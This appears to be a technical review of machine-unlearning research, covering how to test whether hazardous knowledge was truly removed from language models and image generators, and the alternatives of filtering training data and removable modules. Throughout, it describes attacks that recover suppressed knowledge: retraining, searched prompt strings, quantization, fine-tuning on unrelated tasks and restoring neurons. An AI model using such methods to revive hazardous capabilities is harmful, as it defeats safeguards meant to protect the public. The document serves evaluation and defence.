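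The researchers collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply the unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the edited model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the last fifth. Retraining should also restore the last fifth if the edit taught the model a general habit of withholding such facts, but not if the edit removed them, because learning the year of one event does not help with another.

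Deeb and Roger mainly used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and sets of 785 facts. Three sets cover facts the model learned in its original training: twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They compared RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on incorrect answers. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, but retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so an edit that worked on only one format would also fail the test.

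The recovery rate is the edited model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This comparison is needed because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score. For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent when the edit had lowered accuracy on the material to be kept by no more than 5 per cent. RMU did no better when it was allowed to lower that accuracy further. Even when it fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

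The recovery rate is somewhat flattering to the attacker, because it ignores guessing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model scores 65 per cent on four-option questions and the edited model 57 per cent after retraining. Then

$$\frac{57}{65}\approx 0.88\qquad\text{but}\qquad\frac{57-25}{65-25}=0.80$$

so the model has kept 88 per cent of the raw accuracy but 80 per cent of the accuracy above chance. A model that had lost everything would still have a raw recovery rate of 38 per cent, since $25/65\approx0.38$. The difference grows when the original model is weaker. With an original score of 45 per cent, a raw rate of 88 per cent means that only 73 per cent of the margin above chance survived. The correction does not overturn the finding, but "88 per cent of the knowledge" would be a wrong way to report it.

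The test also depends on whether the facts are independent. The researchers checked this with a fourth set, of invented people with random years of birth. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent after retraining on four fifths of them. This was the best of many training runs, so it is close enough to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The three sets of real facts have no similar check on a model that had never seen them, and a model might guess the year of a real event from its knowledge of the period.

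Because the birthdays were invented, the model first had to learn them in a short extra round of training. After unlearning, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient ascent and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35 per cent, not far from what guessing would give. Those two methods had failed on real knowledge but looked fairly successful on recently added knowledge. Results on TOFU's invented authors may be too favourable for the same reason.

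Deeb and Roger then tried to defeat their own test. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until the model answered 98 per cent correctly, and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The knowledge therefore had to remain in the first half. They also made the model keep other birthdays, so that the changes could not simply hide all of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent.

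An edit could still pass the test if it hid each fact in a different way, because recovering one fact would not help recover the others. The test also does not cover skills, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that do not help with one another. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a forum post, argues that removing facts could also remove many skills, since writing Python depends on facts about Python's syntax. That may work for removing a skill, but it does not provide independent facts for testing whether the skill is gone.

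### Edits designed to resist relearning

Some developers have tried to make retraining harder. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. Deeb and Roger obtained a model trained with RepNoise from the method's designers and tried many settings for retraining it. With the best settings, the model did as well on the held-out facts as the original model did after the same kind of training. They did not test TAR, another method meant to resist retraining, but they note that its designers found it vulnerable to retraining that changes only a small number of added weights.

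A failed retraining attempt can mean only that the tester used the wrong settings. A method that slows the usual kind of training may look like removal until someone tries another kind, and the developer has to defend against all of them. Slowing an attacker can still be worthwhile if it makes retraining expensive, but it doesn't show that the concept or fact is gone from the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and that a little more training can remove it. If unlearning mostly works this way, better wrappers are unlikely to solve the problem. Two groups have changed the original training. *Deep Ignorance* filters hazardous texts out of the data, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train a model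 so that dangerous knowledge collects in separate modules, which the developer can switch off. Neither result shows that an ordinary model edited after training can withstand relearning.

### Two kinds of hiding

Retraining can show that an edit hid something, but not how. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the small units within each layer, before and after unlearning. They used models that other researchers had published after unlearning the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Dunlap works at Anthropic, and Shone did the work in the company's fellowship programme.

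The figures come from *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. According to the article, the study covered 23 models and scored the 1,987 questions in two ways. In the usual method, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and some models scored close to chance. The second method leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. With this method, 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

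The second method adds no training and no information about the answer, which makes it a cleaner test than relearning. It still needs allowance for chance. Suppose that the original model answered half of the questions correctly. It would then have known about a third of them and guessed another sixth correctly, because

$$\frac13+\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac12$$

A third of the questions counted as "known" would be lucky guesses. If guesses in the two formats are independent, a model that had kept all its knowledge would rank the correct answer first on about 75 per cent of these questions, and one that had lost it all would do so on about 25 per cent. "Most" therefore means a model kept at least half of what it had known. Some correct answers may also sound more plausible than the wrong ones, which would help a never-trained model too.

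新智元 describes two ways in which the knowledge stayed hidden. In the first, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption in the computation that would normally lead to the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The methods that looked best on the usual test, with scores near chance, hide the knowledge in this way.

In the second kind, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. The article assigns gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR to this group. These methods strengthen a set of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times for most methods and by hundreds of times for TAR. Suppression in the last layers fits the losses of gradient ascent and NPO, since a change near the output is enough to make an answer improbable.

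Neither kind is the same as refusing to answer. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for a refusal mechanism in models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material with six methods, including RMU and NPO. Only one model had a mechanism clear enough to isolate, and switching it off cut that model's refusal rate from 98 per cent to zero. A test that checks only for learned refusal would therefore miss most cases of hiding.

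The strongest evidence that the knowledge remains comes from small changes to the edited models. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons of the kind studied to their earlier state made some of the suppressed correct answers rank first again. Because the earlier state comes from the original model, restoring it could in principle have reintroduced the knowledge, but a few dozen neurons can hardly hold the answers to hundreds of questions. In a companion study reported in the same article, removing a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

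K-FADE and CUT, two other unlearning methods, shift a model's internal state in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled that shift, the edited models ranked the correct answer first on 72 to 84 per cent of the questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. One direction shared by all the questions cannot contain a different answer for each, so the answers must already have been in the edited models. Models like these would probably not be among the 14, because they ranked the correct answer first on fewer than half of the questions before the shift was cancelled. That count may therefore understate how many of the 23 models still held the knowledge.

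## What a recovery test can and cannot show

Prompts, like white-box tests, may supply the information they seem to recover. A detailed description may be enough for any good image generator to produce the target, and a question may contain its own answer. In either case, a model that never learned the target might give the same result.

There is good evidence that image generators can draw things that were not in their training data. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small generators on some combinations of shape, colour and size, and found that they could learn to draw the missing combinations. Success on a new combination depends on the product of the success rates for each property. A generator that gets each of three properties right half the time succeeds in 12.5 per cent of pictures, while one that gets each right 95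 per cent of the time succeeds in 86 per cent. A generator trained on foxes, wolves and other pets, but no dogs, might therefore draw something like a dog from a good description. The long descriptions that Wei and colleagues used add detail, so they may also supply more of the target.

### The 2025 critique

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this objection on language models. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author, and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, so the invented authors apparently share patterns that make some answers easier to guess. This conclusion depends on no author having questions in both the training set and the held-out set. If the conclusion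 holds, retraining an edited model on part of TOFU could raise its score on the rest even after a perfect edit.

Another of their targets was a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues, who had used an automated search to find a 100-token string. Placed before each question, it raised an edited model's score on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues point out that the string has room for the answers. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it can carry

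$$100\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}$$

and they estimate that the correct answers need about 1,430. The true requirement is lower, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. By a standard result in information theory, 55 per cent accuracy on 1,300 four-option questions needs at least

$$1{,}300\,\big[2-H(0.55)-0.45\log_2 3\big]\approx 380\ \text{bits}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. But having room for the answers doesn't mean that the string contains them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers. It did use the original model's internal states as a guide, which leaves a possible leak, though probably a small one.

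To show that a prompt can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted. They used seven questions to search for a string on this copy, then gave the string to the original model. The original model's score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. This is an extreme case because the copy had memorised the answers. The string may also have helped the original model use knowledge it already contained.

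The paper's most damaging result is that the score depends on how testers read the answers. With the searched string, the edited model scored 53.9 per cent when testers took the most probable letter, but 26.3 per cent when they used the text of the answer. The paper describes this second score in two ways. If testers took the most probable of four answer texts, 26.3 per cent is close to guessing. If the model had to write the answer itself, guessing would score far lower, and 26.3 per cent could be substantial recovery. Retraining showed a similar gap, especially after NPO, with the edited models regaining the original score by letter but not by text.

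These findings weaken Łucki and colleagues' result with the searched string, as well as claims of near-complete recovery that rest only on the choice of a letter. They weaken another result from the same 2024 study much less. Retraining an RMU model on just five examples from the retain set raised its biology score from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, compared with 64.4 before unlearning. Five examples of permitted material can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. They could have restored the model's ability to pick a letter, but the model would still have needed to know which letter was right.

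Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information as possible to the model ("minimal information injection") and should cover the ways people will actually use the model, including open-ended questions ("downstream task awareness").

### Never-trained controls

The objection is much weaker if the tester runs the same test on a control model that was never trained on the erased concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edited generator draws a dog in 30 per cent of its pictures when given a description of one. If the control draws a dog in 28 per cent, the description accounts for nearly all of the edited model's dogs. If the control does so in only 2 per cent, most of them must come from something that the edit left behind. When the test involves a prompt search or retraining, the tester has to repeat the whole procedure on the control, because a prompt found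 on the edited model may not work on the control.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) includes controls that test how well learned vectors produce concepts that were rare in or missing from a model's training data. In a comparison of two generators trained on handwritten digits, a learned vector for zero worked worse on the one trained without zeros. In Stable Diffusion, learned vectors also worked much worse for film characters with few or no pictures in the training data than for well-represented ones. These controls support the paper's main result, that learned vectors raised the average recognition rate for ten erased objects from 0.2 to 60 per cent after ESD and from 3 to 59 per cent after UCE. But the paper shows the control results only as example pictures, so it is unclear how much of the 60 per cent is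 due to the learned vectors themselves rather than to knowledge left in the model after erasure.

Inverted pictures need a control even more. *M-ErasureBench* counted them as evidence that a concept remained, but *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that inversion partly reproduces even a church picture cut into shuffled patches. After the researchers put the patches back in order, the reconstruction's CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10 per cent lower than the original's, although a classifier no longer recognised a church. The generator had presumably never learned the shuffled picture, so partly reproducing a picture does not by itself show that a concept remained. The researchers point out that the shuffled picture needs less probable noise and is reconstructed less well. The probability of the noise is therefore a better measure than whether the picture can be reproduced.

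Controls, meaning models never trained on the fact being tested, are easy to produce for invented facts like TOFU's, and MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles and books, also has them. For facts from a model's original training, a control requires retraining, which Shankar and colleagues call computationally infeasible for modern language models. A model older than the fact can be used instead, as Phi-1.5 can for TOFU. It can show how much of the answer the test itself supplies, but it differs from the edited model in other ways, and it doesn't help with knowledge that has been on the web for decades.

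### Tests that cannot supply the answer

Some tests avoid the objection without a control because they add no information about the target. One is quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. The rounded weights are calculated from the edited ones, so they cannot contain any fact that the edited weights did not. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan and colleagues rounded the weights of a model that had unlearned MUSE's books with NPO. Its score on questions about the books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, NPO's score stayed at 28 per cent after rounding.

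Training on an unrelated task is nearly as clean a test of whether knowledge survived unlearning. Fan and colleagues used NPO to unlearn WMDP's biology material from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Training the unlearned model on school mathematics raised its biology score from 36 to 60 per cent, and training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised the score to 70 per cent. Neither task teaches hazardous biology, though either might repair a damaged ability to answer questions. After unlearning with RMU, the same kinds of training left the score between 32 and 35 per cent.

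The unrelated text that revived ELM's biology knowledge changed more than the format of the model's replies. Jang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's internal layers, and the classifiers became accurate when the unrelated text was present.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much information about the forgotten material remains in a model's internal representations, and finds that attacks succeed more often on models where more remains. This pattern would be less likely if attacks mainly supplied their own answers. But the correlation doesn't show how much of any single result came from the test.

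### What a failed attack leaves open

Testers can also make the opposite error and treat a failed attack as proof of removal. Suppose that a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate $p$ still compatible with this at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05$$

which gives about 1 per cent. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

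A rate of one in 1,000 can matter a great deal. A prompt that works that rarely will succeed at least once in 5,000 tries with probability

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 0.993$$

or 99.3 per cent. The same prompt would fail in all 300 of the tester's attempts about 74 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what later users will try. Three hundred small variations on one prompt provide much less evidence than 300 separate attempts, and failures with one kind of attack don't limit how often another kind might succeed. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* shows examples in which a prompt search failed to recover the target from models erased with gradient ascent or STEREO. When the researchers added noise during generation, the same prompt and starting noise produced the target.

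### One answer or the best of many

Most unlearning benchmarks let the model give one answer, built from the most probable token at each step. Deployed chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so a user who asks again can get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure how much the most revealing of $k$ answers gives away. If a tester generates $n$ answers to a question and $c$ of them reveal the fact, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ answers does so is

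$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The average over single answers cannot replace this measure. Two models can each reveal a fact in 1 per cent of answers, one because every try at any question has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, and the other because it always reveals the answer to one question in 100 and never the others. With 128 tries per question, the first model reveals 72 per cent of the facts and the second reveals 1 per cent.

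The table shows the percentage of TOFU questions for which at least one of a small Llama model's 200 answers to each question implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly adds the model's most revealing answers to the forget set.

| Model | 1 try | 8 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
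| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Never-trained control | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |

The last row shows that a control model that never learned the facts also produced 62 per cent of them in 128 tries. In an example from MUSE, it gave the new number of a Polish bus route that had been 666. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget is therefore too strong. Measured against the control, NPO achieved 69 per cent of the possible reduction with one try and 53 per cent with 128, so it removed much of what the model had learned, but not all of it.

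BLUR-NPO and RULE score below the control, but a lower score does not necessarily mean better unlearning. A model that gives the right answer less often than one that never learned it may be suppressing that answer, which requires retaining some information about it. For example, if a model always answered a yes-or-no question wrongly, anyone who knew this could infer the right answer. RULE's low scores could also have a cause other than retained knowledge, such as vaguer answers.

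### Multiple-choice scores and free answers

Fan and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, in both multiple-choice and free-answer form. For free answers, a second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The table gives results for two of the methods as percentages. The last column is the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

| Model and method | Multiple choice | Free answers | MMLU |
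|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO | 28 | 2 | 46 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 27 | 16 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5, NPO | 36 | 28 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5, RMU | 32 | 34 | 76 |

On Llama 3, multiple-choice scores were almost the same after RMU and NPO, but free answers were correct eight times as often after RMU as after NPO. Before unlearning, 70 per cent of free answers were correct, so even RMU had a large effect. Three judges ranked the two methods in the same order.

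NPO's 2 per cent is not good evidence of cleaner forgetting, however. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had made all four answer letters about equally improbable and often left the model writing gibberish, while RMU had mostly changed the letters' ranking. On Qwen2.5, the RMU model's free answers revealed only slightly more than the NPO model's. But the RMU model still solved 90 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while the NPO model solved none. Their MMLU scores, 76 and 72 per cent, barely reflect this difference.

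Free answers are not always the stricter test. In Shone and Dunlap's study of edited models, ranking the full text of the answers revealed knowledge that choosing a letter had hidden, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues found. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence of a low score in the other.

### What an evaluation should report

A trustworthy evaluation should report at least the following:

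- What counts as the target, fixed before the test, and what access the testers had.
- Results on the same test for the original model, the edited model and a never-trained control. Where a control is too expensive, the evaluation should include a test that cannot supply the answer, or one on held-out facts like Deeb and Roger's.
- Everything the test gave the model, including example pictures, hints in prompts, and the content and amount of any further training. Feng and colleagues suggest setting a fixed "injection budget" for this.
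- The number of prompts, the number of tries per prompt and the sampling settings, with both the average result and the best of many tries. If no attempt succeeded, the report should give the highest rate that the number of attempts leaves possible.
- Scores for multiple-choice and free answers in language models, or for names and descriptions in image generators, together with the damage to unrelated abilities.
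- The judge's error rate on outputs from edited models, since automatic judges made mistakes both in EMMA and in the Amherst and Microsoft study.

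## Keeping the material out of training instead of removing it later

A never-trained control is the natural standard for a claim of removal, but even it can do fairly well on the target. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out whole categories. To measure the effect, they used a ratio of training effort:

$$\frac{C(\ell_{\text{filtered}})}{C(\ell_{\text{full}})}$$

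Here $\ell$ is a model's average error in predicting text from a missing category, and $C(\ell)$ is the amount of training after which a model that sees everything reaches that error. A ratio of 1 means that filtering had no effect. For stories about a deadline, the ratio was 0.65, so the filtered model, which had never read one, predicted them as well as the full model did after 65 per cent of its training. This is presumably because other stories teach most of what a model needs to predict them. An edit that pushed the ratio to zero would have removed far more than knowledge specific to deadline stories.

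For hazardous knowledge, this comparison requires training at least two large models from scratch. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this and released the models.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of key terms, which a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the hazardous subject. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which decides whether to drop it. More than 90 per cent of documents never reach the classifier, so running it took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The strongest version of the filter omits the classifier and drops everything the list catches, about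 8 per cent of the main corpus and 9 per cent of the material for the final training phase. The classifier would have kept nearly half of the documents caught in that final phase, so the strongest filter discards a lot of harmless text.

WMDP's original biology questions are a poor test of knowledge because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test that scores the text of each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

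The filtered models scored at chance on the second test and well below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, with no clear loss of general ability. Circuit Breaking, an editing method that redirects a model's activations on hazardous text, lowered the multiple-choice scores even more than filtering did. This is probably because it disrupted the model's answering, not because it removed the knowledge better. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

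The researchers then trained the filtered models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that this is a modest attack in absolute terms, since each run took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Even WMDP's fairly harmless data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

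Filtering seems less useful against unwanted behaviour. Models that other groups had trained without toxic text did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that a model needs no precise facts to produce abuse, while hazardous science depends on details found in few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

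### Later trials with medicine and viruses

Several later studies filter medical text out of the training data as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because even small models learn enough medicine to measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove single words and phrases instead of whole documents. One reason is that a model can learn a surprising amount from a few stray sentences. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from quotations in English documents.

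For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the ratio of training effort on medical text was about 1/30 after document filtering and below 1/7,000 after token filtering. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same trend for document filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The results for further training are less impressive. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical articles a model had to be trained on before it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. Undoing the stronger form of token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering, the method in *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as many.

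In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated this test and added active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much the model's loss on correct answers rose, compared with an unfiltered model, before any attack.

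| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to medical answers but added little resistance, so the loss before an attack is a poor guide to how long the effect will last. Suppression during training made the attack 20 times longer, but the 2.09 million tokens it took are only about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data.

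The figure of 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is not directly comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the first study measured how well the model predicted medical text. A hundred thousand tokens is perhaps twenty medical papers, which is too little to teach much medicine but enough to make such text easier to predict by teaching the model how medical papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions about the subject, which is a better measure of regained knowledge.

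Training a filtered model on the missing data can undo the effect of filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested three-billion-parameter models that work with protein sequences instead of words, some trained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other measurements closed part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. When the filtered model was trained on the withheld sequences before this fine-tuning, no measurable gap remained.

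### Filtering in released language models

Developers of large models say little about their filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out explicit content and personal data but does not report how much the filters removed. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed data related to cybersecurity from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly three trillion parameters. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still did better than its predecessor.

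This probably doesn't show how a model behaves when it has never seen the material. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the model's size that it has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base may have learned about hacking before the filtering began. Moonshot also wanted to keep general coding skills, which overlap with hacking far more than everyday knowledge overlaps with hazardous biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

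### Filtering the pictures

Stability AI used a classifier to remove explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator released in November 2022. The classifier also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company loosened it for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

The filter only partly worked. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tried 4,703 prompts from a collection that tends to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The classifier may have missed some explicit pictures, and a generator can also produce nudity by combining what it learned from swimwear and classical paintings. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, so the filter may not explain the whole drop.

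Much less is known about the effect of filtering on newer generators. Stability AI says it filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3, and Black Forest Labs says it filtered several kinds of explicit material out of the data for FLUX.1 Kontext. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much this changed without otherwise identical models trained on unfiltered data. The adversarial prompts that Farashah and colleagues tried still produced explicit content from the unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5, so whatever filtering was done, that model can't serve as a control that was never trained on nudity.

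### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces a single model, so a developer who wants to give virologists a model with knowledge of virology, and everyone else a model without it, would have to train two. Gradient routing avoids the second training run by controlling which weights learn from which data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a procedure in which the developer adds extra parts to a network, directs the updates from chosen data into them, and deletes those parts after training.

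Roland and colleagues built the version with the most extensive tests on hazardous subjects. Each layer has a large core module, $E_1$, and a small module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i>1}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads a virology paper in training, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the core learns from it only part of the time. On ordinary text the core always learns, and a random module is sometimes on, so that the core gets used to working with and without the modules. After training, the developer switches a subject off by setting its $m_i$ to zero.

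Researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out. It also resisted further training on about half a million tokens roughly as well as the filtered model did, whereas the same training mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

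Modules have an advantage over filtering when labels are missing, as they usually are in a web-sized corpus. When half of the training data had no labels, the ratio of training effort on restricted subjects was 0.85 after filtering and 0.60 with modules. A filter misses unlabelled virology papers, so the whole network trains on them. With modules, training on the labelled papers first makes one module specialise in virology, and that module then seems to learn most of what is in the unlabelled papers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found direct signs of this by tracking which weights each example changed in training. Unlabelled examples of the restricted material mainly changed the weights set aside for it.

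*Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses a similar idea for passages that a model would otherwise memorize, giving each repeated passage its own set of neurons. The method isolates passages less well when the labels that link the repetitions are often wrong. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) is the largest use of gradient routing so far, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it concerns behaviour learned in later training, not knowledge from the original corpus.

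This has to happen during training, so it cannot help with a finished model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later steps, such as training a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. If a developer publishes the weights with the modules included, anyone can switch them back on.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation starts from a model that already exists. The developer first unlearns the target by an ordinary method, even one that only hides it. A new model with random weights, the student, then learns to imitate the unlearned model, the teacher. In its usual form, distillation minimises

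$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The student learns only from what the teacher puts out, so knowledge that stays hidden inside the teacher should not reach it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, on language and arithmetic tasks. According to Rathi and Radford, the resulting student models can match a model trained only on harmless data. The students were small, however. *Deep Ignorance* notes that they had at most 500 million parameters and faced at most 500 steps of hostile training.

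With distillation, the developer doesn't have to find every hazardous document, because the student learns from a teacher whose hazardous answers have been suppressed. But it takes a lot of compute, since each student in the study trained for as many steps as the original model. The student may also learn whatever the teacher doesn't fully suppress, such as a correct answer that the teacher never outputs but still gives a raised probability.

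### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Even after perfect filtering of its training data, a capable language model can use the missing knowledge if a user puts it in the prompt, much as a person can play an unfamiliar card game after reading the rules. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that because of this ability, known as in-context learning, unlearning cannot regulate content on its own. Their argument also covers exact unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never trained on the data, so it applies equally to filtering the training data. They conclude that developers will still need filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

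*Deep Ignorance* measured the effect with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the right abstract. Circuit Breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so there is reason to combine it with filtering. No combination withstood an attacker who first trained the model on the subject and then supplied the abstract.

The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract at hand, so the test shows only that a filtered model can read, and leaves open whether it can plan or solve problems with what it has read. The researchers also argued that an attacker who can find the right passage gains little from a model that repeats it. O'Brien (2026), one of the study's two lead researchers, no longer finds this argument reassuring. He writes on the forum LessWrong that he had thought too much in terms of the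 chatbots of 2025. He can program, yet still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who has all the relevant papers could still benefit from a model that can work with them. O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for models with public weights, and worries that his study made filtering look too effective.

A model trained on filtered data has to be given the missing knowledge, which can be useful when a company runs the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving trusted users access to a database of restricted material and withholding it from everyone else. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which gives monitoring software more to detect.

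A model might also work out the missing knowledge on its own. One reader objected in a reply to O'Brien that a model with good general chemistry and physics could reconstruct a dangerous method from first principles if someone described the desired effect without naming it. Preventing this would mean removing the general science too, or the ability to reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

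The scaling results give some reason to doubt that this happens easily, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters. But these results mostly measure how well a model predicts text, and models of that size reason poorly. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip through a filter or that it finds with a search tool.

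## Claims that hazardous knowledge has been removed

Developers who use unlearning have to make a claim about the finished model, which is much harder to check than a report from developers who filter their training data about what they left out.

### What researchers and companies have claimed

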